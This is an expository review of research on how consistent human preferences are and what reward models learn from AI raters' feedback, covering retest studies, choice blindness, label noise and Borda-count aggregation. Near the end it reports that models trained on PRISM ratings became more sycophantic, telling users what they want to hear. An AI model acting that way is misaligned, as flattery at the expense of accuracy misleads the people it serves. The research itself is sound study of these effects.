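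Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Slovic and Tversky gave their students a respectable argument for staying inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a conflict with a rule they had just endorsed, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer argued with participants face to face. Some people may have revised their answers to please the researcher. The revisions are still evidence that many people regard some of their inconsistencies as mistakes, which is hard to explain if they have no standards apart from the question in front of them. They are weaker evidence that the revised answer is what the person wanted all along. A researcher could test that by varying the order in which the conflict is presented, to see whether people settle on the same answer, and by asking them again months later.

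### Which differences between answers are legitimate?

A person can have good reasons to answer differently on two occasions. She may have learned something, need something different, or be answering in another role, as when a doctor rates medical advice for colleagues and then for patients. A change in her answer is arbitrary if it comes from something she wouldn't accept as a reason, such as the order of the options or the wording of an equivalent question.

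Hunger can be a legitimate influence on what someone chooses to eat, but it can also be an arbitrary one. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Someone who expects to be hungry when the snack arrives has a reason to prefer a Mars bar to an apple. But the workers were also more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even if the delivery time was the same. That influence was arbitrary because their hunger while choosing had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later.

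Whether an influence on someone's answer counts as an error also depends on the purpose of the question. Gregory and colleagues suspect that people would want more money for a damaged habitat if a chemical company they detested had caused the damage. Their dislike of the company is relevant to a forecast of how they will vote on a clean-up, but it may be legally irrelevant to how much the company owes. Similarly, a tired rater may prefer a short answer. Her fatigue is informative if the developer wants to know what tired users like, but it is a source of mistakes if her task is to judge whether a long answer contains a dangerous error.

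Asking people whether they endorse an influence on their answer would separate legitimate from arbitrary variation in many cases, but it helps less when the influence changes how they see the options. Infante and colleagues draw on the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that decision theory can't establish on its own which options count as the same. Joe may see a choice between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". If he chooses differently when the two are swapped, he contradicts himself only if an observer has decided that position doesn't matter. A developer who wants to separate the two kinds of variation therefore has to decide in advance what the ratings are for.

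### Deprivation and life-changing choices

People can sincerely endorse a stable preference that they acquired in a troubling way. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that shrink to fit what is available without the person noticing, as in the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows, although there was little reason to think the widows were healthier.

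Contentment with little doesn't always mean that circumstances have shaped someone's desires without their noticing. Elster distinguished this from shaping one's desires deliberately. Slovic, too, recommends managing one's own preferences, and quotes the Talmud's description of a rich person as one "who is content with his portion". An outsider may also mistake deprived people for content when they still want more but have learned not to say so, or are making the best of bad options. Offering the missing option is a better test than asking about it. If the fox in the fable of the sour grapes eats the grapes as soon as he can reach them, his earlier indifference was not a good guide to his interests.

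L. A. Paul raised a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. She might be glad of her decision either way, since she may come to value parenthood above everything she gave up for it, or go on valuing her freedom if she doesn't have a child. Her present preferences don't settle which future preferences she should aim for.

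She could find out how similar people fared, but Paul thinks that relying on such evidence alone would mean setting aside her own point of view on one of the most personal decisions of her life. Paul suggests choosing based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. The person can answer that question, but answering it doesn't determine how much weight the preferences of her future self deserve. More careful elicitation can't determine this either, because the problem isn't a lack of information about what she wants now.

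### Should AI systems aim at preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that these problems make preferences the wrong target for AI systems.

- A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. A developer who doesn't know the reason will have trouble predicting what the person would want in a new situation.
- Some options may have no ranking. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good, and a single numerical score can't represent that.
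- Preferences change, and when the change comes from addiction or oppression, the later preferences have no better claim than the earlier ones.
- Raters seldom report what they want for themselves anyway. They usually judge how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person and refuse to harm others. They accept that scores based on preferences can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort.

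One reply is that an AI could aim at informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a good answer when people change their minds by learning. It doesn't help Paul's prospective parent, since extra thought won't tell her which of her future selves to favour. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* treats alignment as governing how preferences develop, but someone then has to decide which changes are improvements.

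A harder objection is that standards depend on human judgement too. Someone must judge whether an answer was helpful or harmless, and the wording and order of the options can affect that judgement as much as they affect a preference. Defenders of preferences can add that a standard for AI is simply what people prefer AI to do, all things considered. The dispute is then partly about words, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example where the distinction affects what a developer learns. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but also judge that it shouldn't reproduce them. A developer who asks only "Which do you prefer?" can't tell whether people answered according to what they would enjoy or what the model should do. The argument best supports naming the standard and the role when collecting ratings.

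*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Every paper in the sample cited at least one of four influential works, and most of those four are about training on human feedback, so the sample probably leans towards preference-based methods.

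### Better ways to ask

Gregory and colleagues looked for better methods because people have trouble putting a price on nature. In surveys, Toronto residents were willing to pay almost as much to clean up the lakes in a small part of Ontario as to clean up all the lakes in the province. In another study, 35% of people either refused to name a price for cleaner air or said zero while reporting elsewhere that they valued it highly. Gregory and colleagues conclude that researchers who ask such questions should act less like archaeologists uncovering existing values and more like architects helping to build defensible ones.

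One proposal is to break the question into parts. People first list what matters to them, then score each option on each item, then decide how much weight to give each item. For example, someone comparing two plans for a wetland might give wildlife a weight of 0.5, flood protection 0.3 and recreation 0.2.

| Plan | Wildlife | Flood protection | Recreation | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 62 |
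| B | 50 | 90 | 60 | 64 |

Plan B wins narrowly. If she raises the weight on wildlife to 0.6 and lowers the others to 0.25 and 0.15, plan A wins 65.5 to 61.5. A single overall rating would not have shown how much the result depends on that weight. Gregory and colleagues also cite research in which simple combinations of people's judgements about the parts accurately predicted the value of the whole, in cases where that value was known. People judging a complex option all at once tend to use less of the information than they think they do.

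The weights remain a weak point, because the road safety experiment suggests that people's trade-offs depend on how they are asked about them. The list of what matters can also leave out things people value. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, found that stories and images helped people express a broader range of environmental values. People without special training can still use the method. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, combined it with focus groups to elicit the values of West German lay people on long-term energy policy.

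The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. Texas electricity companies ran eight such polls between 1996 and 1998. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than 80%. Such a large change suggests that the first answers were not well considered. But the second answers may not have been the customers' true views, since the briefing papers, experts and other participants could all have influenced them.

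In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested a method of eliciting values for AI. A chatbot interviewed people about how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as a girl's request for advice about abortion, and summarised what each person thought the AI should pay attention to. Other participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser about that situation. The researchers joined the values with arrows pointing towards those judged wiser and called the result a moral graph. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest even though no one had labelled those people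 as experts.

The evidence for these methods is hard to compare because researchers measured something different for each one. People can feel well represented and still answer differently a month later, and the chatbot's summaries may have made their values sound more settled than they were. The evidence for improved judgement is strongest for decomposition, though it comes mainly from questions where researchers could check the answer. A direct comparison would use a different method with each of several similar groups, vary the wording, and see which group's answers changed least.

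### What people say they want from AI, and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated values with their ratings of AI answers, using PRISM data from 1,396 people who rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Before using any model, participants marked on sliders how important qualities such as factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness were to them. Each then had about six conversations. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

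Length had the strongest link with the scores, although none of the sliders was about length. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, controlling for the model that wrote it and other features of the text. Relevance to the message was associated with scores 3.69 points higher, and lists and headings with scores 1.93 points higher. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" were associated with scores 2.14 points lower. Cautious wording made almost no difference.

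The researchers checked whether people who said a quality mattered more to them also rewarded it more in their ratings. They measured each quality in three ways. The simplest was a single text feature, such as the number of figures and capitalised words for factuality. The second combined all the text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions of the quality. The third was other participants' average impression of the model that wrote the answer. The numbers below are roughly how many more rating points a one-standard-deviation increase in a quality earned when the rater's stated priority for that quality was one standard deviation higher.

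| Measure of the quality | Tested alone | All three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Single text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combined text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's impressions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The estimates for the single text feature are indistinguishable from zero. People who said factuality mattered most to them did not give more credit for figures and names, but they did tend to favour models that other people found factual. This makes sense if people state their priorities in terms of what they perceive, because the chosen text features poorly matched what people perceived. The density of figures and names had almost no link with how factual people thought an answer was, though longer answers did seem more factual to them.

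Chen and colleagues tested whether people simply favoured models that were better all round, since a model that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the rest. The link disappeared when they paired each priority with impressions of a different quality, such as people's concern for safety with a model's reputation for creativity. With the correct pairings, a weaker link remained after they removed the models' general reputation. However, averages over many people are less noisy than features of one answer, which may account for some of the gap between the measures.

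Written comments were a better guide to the weight people gave to length than their relative priorities on the sliders, which didn't predict it. Some participants asked for shorter or longer answers in their feedback. Those who leaned more towards shorter answers gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in how often they asked. The pattern held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing the scores they had already given. The computer rules that sorted the comments found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader identified, so these results come mainly from people who asked explicitly.

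Participants' explanations of their choices usually matched their impressions of the answers but had little connection with the answers' measured features. For example, someone who said she chose an answer because it was factual usually also rated it as factual. She may have been reporting her impression accurately without knowing that the answer's length had contributed to it. But she gave both the explanation and the rating at the end of the conversation, so she could also have made them match.

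This pattern resembles Fischhoff's account, in which people hold broad values and have to work out what these imply for a particular case. It gives less support to Plott's, because people with more experience of language models didn't match their stated priorities more closely. Participants differed in lasting ways, especially over length, but six conversations were far too few to measure one person's tastes. Estimates of each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average.

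Knowing a participant's own wishes therefore barely improved predictions of her choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding personal information raised that by at most 0.13 percentage points, a gain achieved with people's written comments and with one other source. A better model of the whole group, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. The participants were paid crowdworkers using 2023 models whose answers had a length limit, and they stated their priorities only once. Chen and colleagues propose asking people directly about concrete features, such as length, before they see any answers, and varying those features in a controlled way.

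## How consistent are the people who rate AI outputs?

Developers usually ask a rater to judge each item only once, so most preference datasets can't show whether they would give the same answer again. The most direct measure of consistency is retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question on a second occasion. Few researchers have measured it for AI outputs, and their samples are small. Others have tested consistency less directly, by rewording an item, asking for both a score and a ranking, or secretly swapping the answer a person chose.

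### Three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They could rate either answer slightly or much better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

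| Strength of first preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

We would expect this overall rate if raters departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, as people did on the least stable cases in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study.

A rater with no preference would match her first choice less than 50% of the time, because answering "about the same" the second time counts as a mismatch. If she gave that answer 18% of the time, as the full sample of 87 people did, her match rate would be about 41%. Slight preferences matched more often than that, but with only 29 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. The difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to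 build their model of what users want.

An AI had chosen the pairs in which memory changed the answer most. Agreement would probably be lower for answers that are more alike.

### Four kinds of response

Chen and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to compare people's stated priorities with their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in the same dataset and sorted responses into four types.

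| Type | What lies behind the score | Example from PRISM | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion about the item | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | Whichever consideration came to mind | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or a failure to read the answer | A reply that merely repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
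| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

They also propose four tests of consistency. If a rater scores the same item differently on two occasions, she may have no attitude to report. If her score depends on which of two equivalent wordings she sees, she is probably constructing a preference. If it depends on the order of the options, she may be answering carelessly. The last test compares her scores for different items that involve the same value, to see whether she holds a coherent position on it.

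In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same model's identical answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

These figures don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classifications also depend heavily on the researchers' own view of the content. For example, they judged that no one could have a preference about a greeting, so they classified responses to greetings as non-attitudes. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content in that category, a result that reflects their rule as much as the raters' behavior. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and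 a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

Hidden context might explain some of the differences too. PRISM participants scored up to four answers at once, using a slider that didn't show the numbers. They could have given the same plain greeting 10 beside three warmer ones and 100 beside three worse ones, much as people valued Hsee's dictionaries differently depending on whether they saw them together.

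Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 56% of similar pairs. These pairs seem to include different models' answers to the same prompt, which often deserve different scores, so the figure is weaker evidence than the 44 exact repeats.

### The same request in other words

To test the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored, from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to an AI were. They found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent.

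| What both versions asked about | Average score for each version | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app by taking it apart | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points, and 70.8% differed by 15 or less. One person gave one of the two reactor requests a score of 100 and the other 0.

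In the other four pairs, one request seemed clearly worse than the other, but 7.9% of the time raters scored the milder request as worse by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, but 6 to a version that asked for a description of the cat's injuries and decline.

Seven pairs are too few to represent harmful requests in general, and a single researcher decided which were equivalent. Someone could reasonably disagree that the two reactor requests were, since one was about ignoring alarms and the other about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A rater might read the second as a clumsy engineering question, but that doesn't easily explain a score of 0. The two questions about the app are harder to tell apart.

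### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores

The ratio compares how much a rater's scores vary among requests on one theme with how much they vary among requests picked at random. It is well below 1 if the theme strongly influences the rater's scores, and about 1 if the theme makes little difference. Raters in the less consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than those in the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

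This kind of inconsistency differs from changing one's answer to the same question. Suppose two raters each score five violent requests, ranging from mild to extreme. One gives all five a 90, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which average 60. If their other scores are equally spread out, the second rater looks both less consistent and more lenient. But she may be drawing finer distinctions between the requests, so the result doesn't show that lenient raters are careless.

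The study does show that the choice of raters matters. The researchers simulated panels of five, counting a score above 50 as a vote that the request was harmful, and report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Their appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two. Borderline verdicts are bound to change when the remaining raters are 13 points harsher, and nobody has established which verdicts were right. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Developers would also struggle to avoid inconsistent raters when hiring, because age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted how consistent a rater was.

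Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistency. They reply that a score with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. They also argue that standard models are poorly suited to errors that tend to be lenient, and that such errors may not average out over many raters. This part of their reply depends on how good their measure of inconsistency is.

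Another objection is that raters weren't paying attention, but the researchers say that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with wording and content. This reply is more convincing for the reactor requests than for the greeting, since someone clicking through a dull task could easily rate the greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers accept that automatic rewards may make human ratings less important, but say developers still rely on ratings for safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in commercial data or how much they affect the finished models.

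### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Many then explained a choice they hadn't made, and the researchers called this choice blindness. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

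Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment with 50 online raters. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the rater to justify the choice. Four times per rater, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters reported none.

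One participant chose an answer that explained how Lucifer's name is connected with the planet Venus. The next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Some raters may have noticed a swap without reporting it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who hadn't reported any swaps. AI models sorted the written justifications by which answer they described, with some manual checking.

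| What the justification described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original choice, without objecting to the swap | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |

The experiment gives little evidence about whether the first choice was sincere. Raters had already chosen before the swap, so it didn't corrupt any preference data. A rater can have a good reason for choosing an answer and forget it a moment later, especially when judging 20 unfamiliar pairs. The justifications give some evidence of a real first preference. Of the 111 that described one of the answers without reporting a swap, 62% described the original choice, although that answer was no longer on the screen.

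The experiment shows that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a rater had that reason when choosing. Retesting raters would be a better check on the choice itself, and Wu suggests this for future work. Wu's raters agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, but this measures agreement between people, not how consistent each rater was.

### How much label error can training absorb?

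To test the effect of unreliable labels, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some pairs. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 90% of the time. If a share s of the labels is reversed, A wins a share 0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s of the comparisons in the data. The table gives the score gap that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from this share, and the accuracy that Wu's smaller reward model actually lost.

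| Labels reversed | Share of wins for A | Score gap that fits | Accuracy lost in Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | none |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Random errors in the labels shrink the gap between the answers' scores well before they change which answer scores higher. Accuracy measures only that order, so a developer who tracks accuracy alone may miss the shrinking gap. In Wu's tests, the average gap halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and at 32.6% for a model with 2 billion.

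It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left much of it intact. This is a concern because people probably waver most on close pairs. But ordinary wavering should do less damage than Wu's reversals, because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, while a wavering rater picks each side some of the time.

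Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained on the partly reversed labels still gave the answers it chose higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This was expected, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. These tests show how a given rate of label errors affects training, but the 91% of swaps that raters didn't report is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

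### Two years later

In 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 of the people who had supplied the PRISM data in 2023. By then, 32.3% used language models every day, up from 5.3%. The researchers showed each participant their own 2023 description of a good AI and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. About 92% agreed that it did. Although 46.8% edited the text, their changes were mostly small. The only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

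Showing people their old statement probably made them look more consistent, since agreeing takes less effort than thinking again. Choice blindness suggests that people may even endorse a statement because they are told it is theirs. Asking them to write a new description before they saw the old one would have been a stricter test. The result is still plausible, because people can keep wanting something as broad as accuracy while greatly changing how they judge particular answers.

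Participants then talked to four models at once, without knowing which was which. Afterwards they ranked the models and gave each conversation a score from 0 to 100. The model they ranked first also got their highest score in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. This figure measures how often people's two answers about the same conversations agreed within one sitting, unlike the similar 68% retest figure from the memory study.

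Participants also said how much they would pay for a week's access to each model. They gave the same model their highest price and highest score 72.3% of the time. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases. However, a person may write more to a model to correct its mistakes rather than because they like it.

The comparison of the four models tested whether it helps to know an individual's ratings. The first was a standard version of Llama, an open model from Meta. The second had further training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and scored 4.33 points higher. The third had the same training but also learned a separate adjustment for each person, which added another 1.46 points. The fourth was a Llama model with a written description of the user in its instructions. The description lowered scores by 3.61 points, partly because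 the model gave shorter answers.

The pooled model's advantage suggests that some of what people liked in 2023 still appealed to them in 2025. The individual gain is small but statistically significant on the scores, while the rankings showed no clear difference between the two models. The gain may be small for at least three reasons. People may mostly like the same things. Each person's ratings may be too few and too noisy to reveal their tastes, as Chen and colleagues' analysis of the same data suggests. Or the pooled model may already adapt to people through the topics they bring up, as Kirk and colleagues propose. Many more ratings from each person would help distinguish the second explanation from the other two.

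### What raters think their ratings are for

A rater may also answer differently because she has a different purpose in mind. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) with the ultimatum game, the money-splitting game that Henrich and colleagues ran in small-scale societies. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, even when they wouldn't benefit from the training.

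Participants could later play again, knowing that nobody would use their responses for training. Those who had trained the AI kept up their changed behaviour, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit. If so, people's choices in a training task may reflect how they want an AI to behave, which can differ from how they would otherwise act. Such choices may be a better guide for a model that is supposed to be fair, but they are a source of error for one that is supposed to predict what people do.

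Raters' beliefs about an AI's ability can have a similar effect. For example, a self-driving car might have a choice between a quick road along a cliff and a slower one inland. The cliff road is better if the car never slips, but a rater who believes the car is clumsy and wants to keep it from going over the cliff should prefer the inland road, even if the videos they rate show perfect driving on both.

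*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated driving. Before judging anything, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster drive and one more cautious one. All the clips showed legal driving.

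People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introduction. The analysis included 46 people per group, from 259 recruits, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. The researchers filtered the data this way to exclude rushed or confused responses, but the filtering makes it hard to know how large the effect would be in ordinary rating work.

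They used a computer simulation to show why raters' beliefs about an agent's control over its moves matter. An agent crossed a small grid with cliffs, and artificial raters judged its routes, assuming that a certain share of its moves would be random. An agent with perfect control earned an average reward of 7.92 when the raters assumed perfect control, but 3.47 when they assumed that half its moves would be random. An agent that really did make half its moves at random did better when the raters assumed this (−7.36) than when they assumed perfect control (−8.45). In most of the cases tested, training worked best when the raters' assumption was correct.

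Two raters with the same values could disagree about a risky answer because one is judging the answer itself and the other is judging how the model might behave after training on the rating. A rater could also change her mind after watching the model fail. A developer who saw only her ratings would have trouble telling this change of mind from carelessness.

### How a group can be steadier than its members

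Inconsistent individuals can still give reproducible results as a group. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *LLMAdBench* where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. In 258 conversations, they placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve raters compared the versions in pairs, and a form of the Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into one score for each position.

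The researchers then measured split-half reliability.

1. They divided the conversations into two random halves and estimated the four position scores separately in each.
2. They calculated the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores.
3. Because each half has only half the data, they adjusted the correlation to 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which estimates the reliability of the full dataset.
4. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

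For overall preference, the reliability was 0.975 when a label marked the advertisement as sponsored and 0.966 when there was no label. Reliability can be this high even if raters would often judge the same pair differently a second time. Without the label, the late position scored 0.352 and the front position 0.132, which implies that late beats front in 0.352/(0.352 + 0.132) = 73% of the comparisons that aren't ties. If each judgement were an independent draw with those odds, two judgements of the same pair would agree only about 60% of the time. But with 129 conversations in each half of the data and no ties, the late position would usually win between about 65% and 80% of the comparisons in a half, so both halves would favour it.

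Individual errors mostly cancel out in the average, as long as they are independent and go in both directions. For example, more than a fifth of raters gave the two versions of the PluriHarms request about the app scores over 30 points apart, yet the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3.

A reliability of 0.97 therefore describes the agreement between two lists of four averages, not the chance that a rater would repeat her answer. A strong shared dislike of one position would produce much of that agreement. Ai and colleagues split the data by conversation, so the same twelve people contributed to both halves, and twelve other people might have liked different positions.

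AI judges can look good on average for the same reason. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each participant and rank the models from that person's conversations. Its results for the whole group correlated with the human ones at 0.99, but it picked the person's favourite in only 40.1% of trials. AI judges can also contradict themselves. When Ai and colleagues used eight leading models as judges and swapped the order of the two versions, the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of comparisons on average.

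Averaging ratings does not remove an influence that pushes most raters in the same direction. The two reactor requests differed by about 15 points on average, and asking more people the same questions would probably not close that gap. The sponsored label moved the preferred position for an advertisement from late in the answer to the end, so each result could be reproduced only under the same conditions.

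In a more worrying example from PRISM-X, an AI grader scored the models' replies for several traits, including sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Each extra point of sycophancy, on a scale of 1 to 10, was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher from the human participants, after accounting for length and the other traits. The association was stronger for specific, concrete replies, at 4.88 points, but the models trained on PRISM ratings had become both more specific and more sycophantic than models without that training. The ratings were consistent enough to change the models, and collecting more would probably have reinforced the sycophancy.

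## What does a model learn from feedback that varies with context?

More ratings help when raters make random mistakes. If raters prefer answer A 70% of the time, the percentage measured from 100 choices will typically be off by about 5 points, and from 10,000 choices by about half a point. Careless clicks pull the percentage towards 50%, as Wu's randomly reversed labels did, but with enough data A is still chosen more often.

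Context effects don't average out in this way. Suppose raters compare a cautious answer with a blunt one. Some have instructions that mention a risk, such as that a wrong answer could injure someone, and they prefer the cautious answer 90% of the time. The rest have instructions that don't mention it, and they prefer the cautious answer 30% of the time. If one third of the labels come from the first setting, the pooled rate is

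(1/3 × 90%) + (2/3 × 30%) = 50%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 50% rate means a score gap of zero. Fitting the two settings separately would give gaps of 2.2 in favour of the cautious answer and 0.85 against it. Raters preferred one answer in each setting, but the reward model learns to score the two answers equally, and more labels in the same proportions would only make the 50% estimate more precise. If half the labels came from the first setting, the pooled rate would be 60% and the cautious answer would score higher. The scores therefore depend partly on how the developer divided the labelling between the settings.

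The problem arises because the reward model isn't given the instructions. If the user's own prompt had mentioned the risk, the reward model could have learned to score cautious answers higher only in those cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an average over contexts is sometimes a fair summary. For example, they think a developer can defend training on a weak preference for A when someone picks A in 75% of contexts. They object when the choices vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers.

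### An accidental voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard method combines hidden contexts by ranking answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

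For example, suppose raters judge three replies to a medical question.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Direct answer | Answer with a warning | Refusal |
| 40% | Answer with a warning | Refusal | Direct answer |

The direct answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The answer with a warning beats the direct answer only 40% of the time, but it always beats the refusal, so its average is 70%. The refusal averages 20%. The answer with a warning gets the highest score, although most raters would choose the direct answer.

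Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives scores of about 1.55 for the answer with a warning, 1.24 for the direct answer and 0 for the refusal. These scores imply that raters prefer the direct answer to the one with a warning 42% of the time, but they actually prefer it 60% of the time. This happens because training matches each answer's total predicted wins to its total actual wins, but doesn't necessarily match its wins against each rival. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any rival, so it must also have more actual wins overall.

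Borda count is a defensible rule, since everyone in the example ranks the answer with a warning first or second, while 40% rank the direct answer last. But the outcome depends on which answers the developer includes, and without the refusal, the direct answer wins 60 to 40. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The same raters can therefore produce different rankings if the developer changes how often they see each pair.

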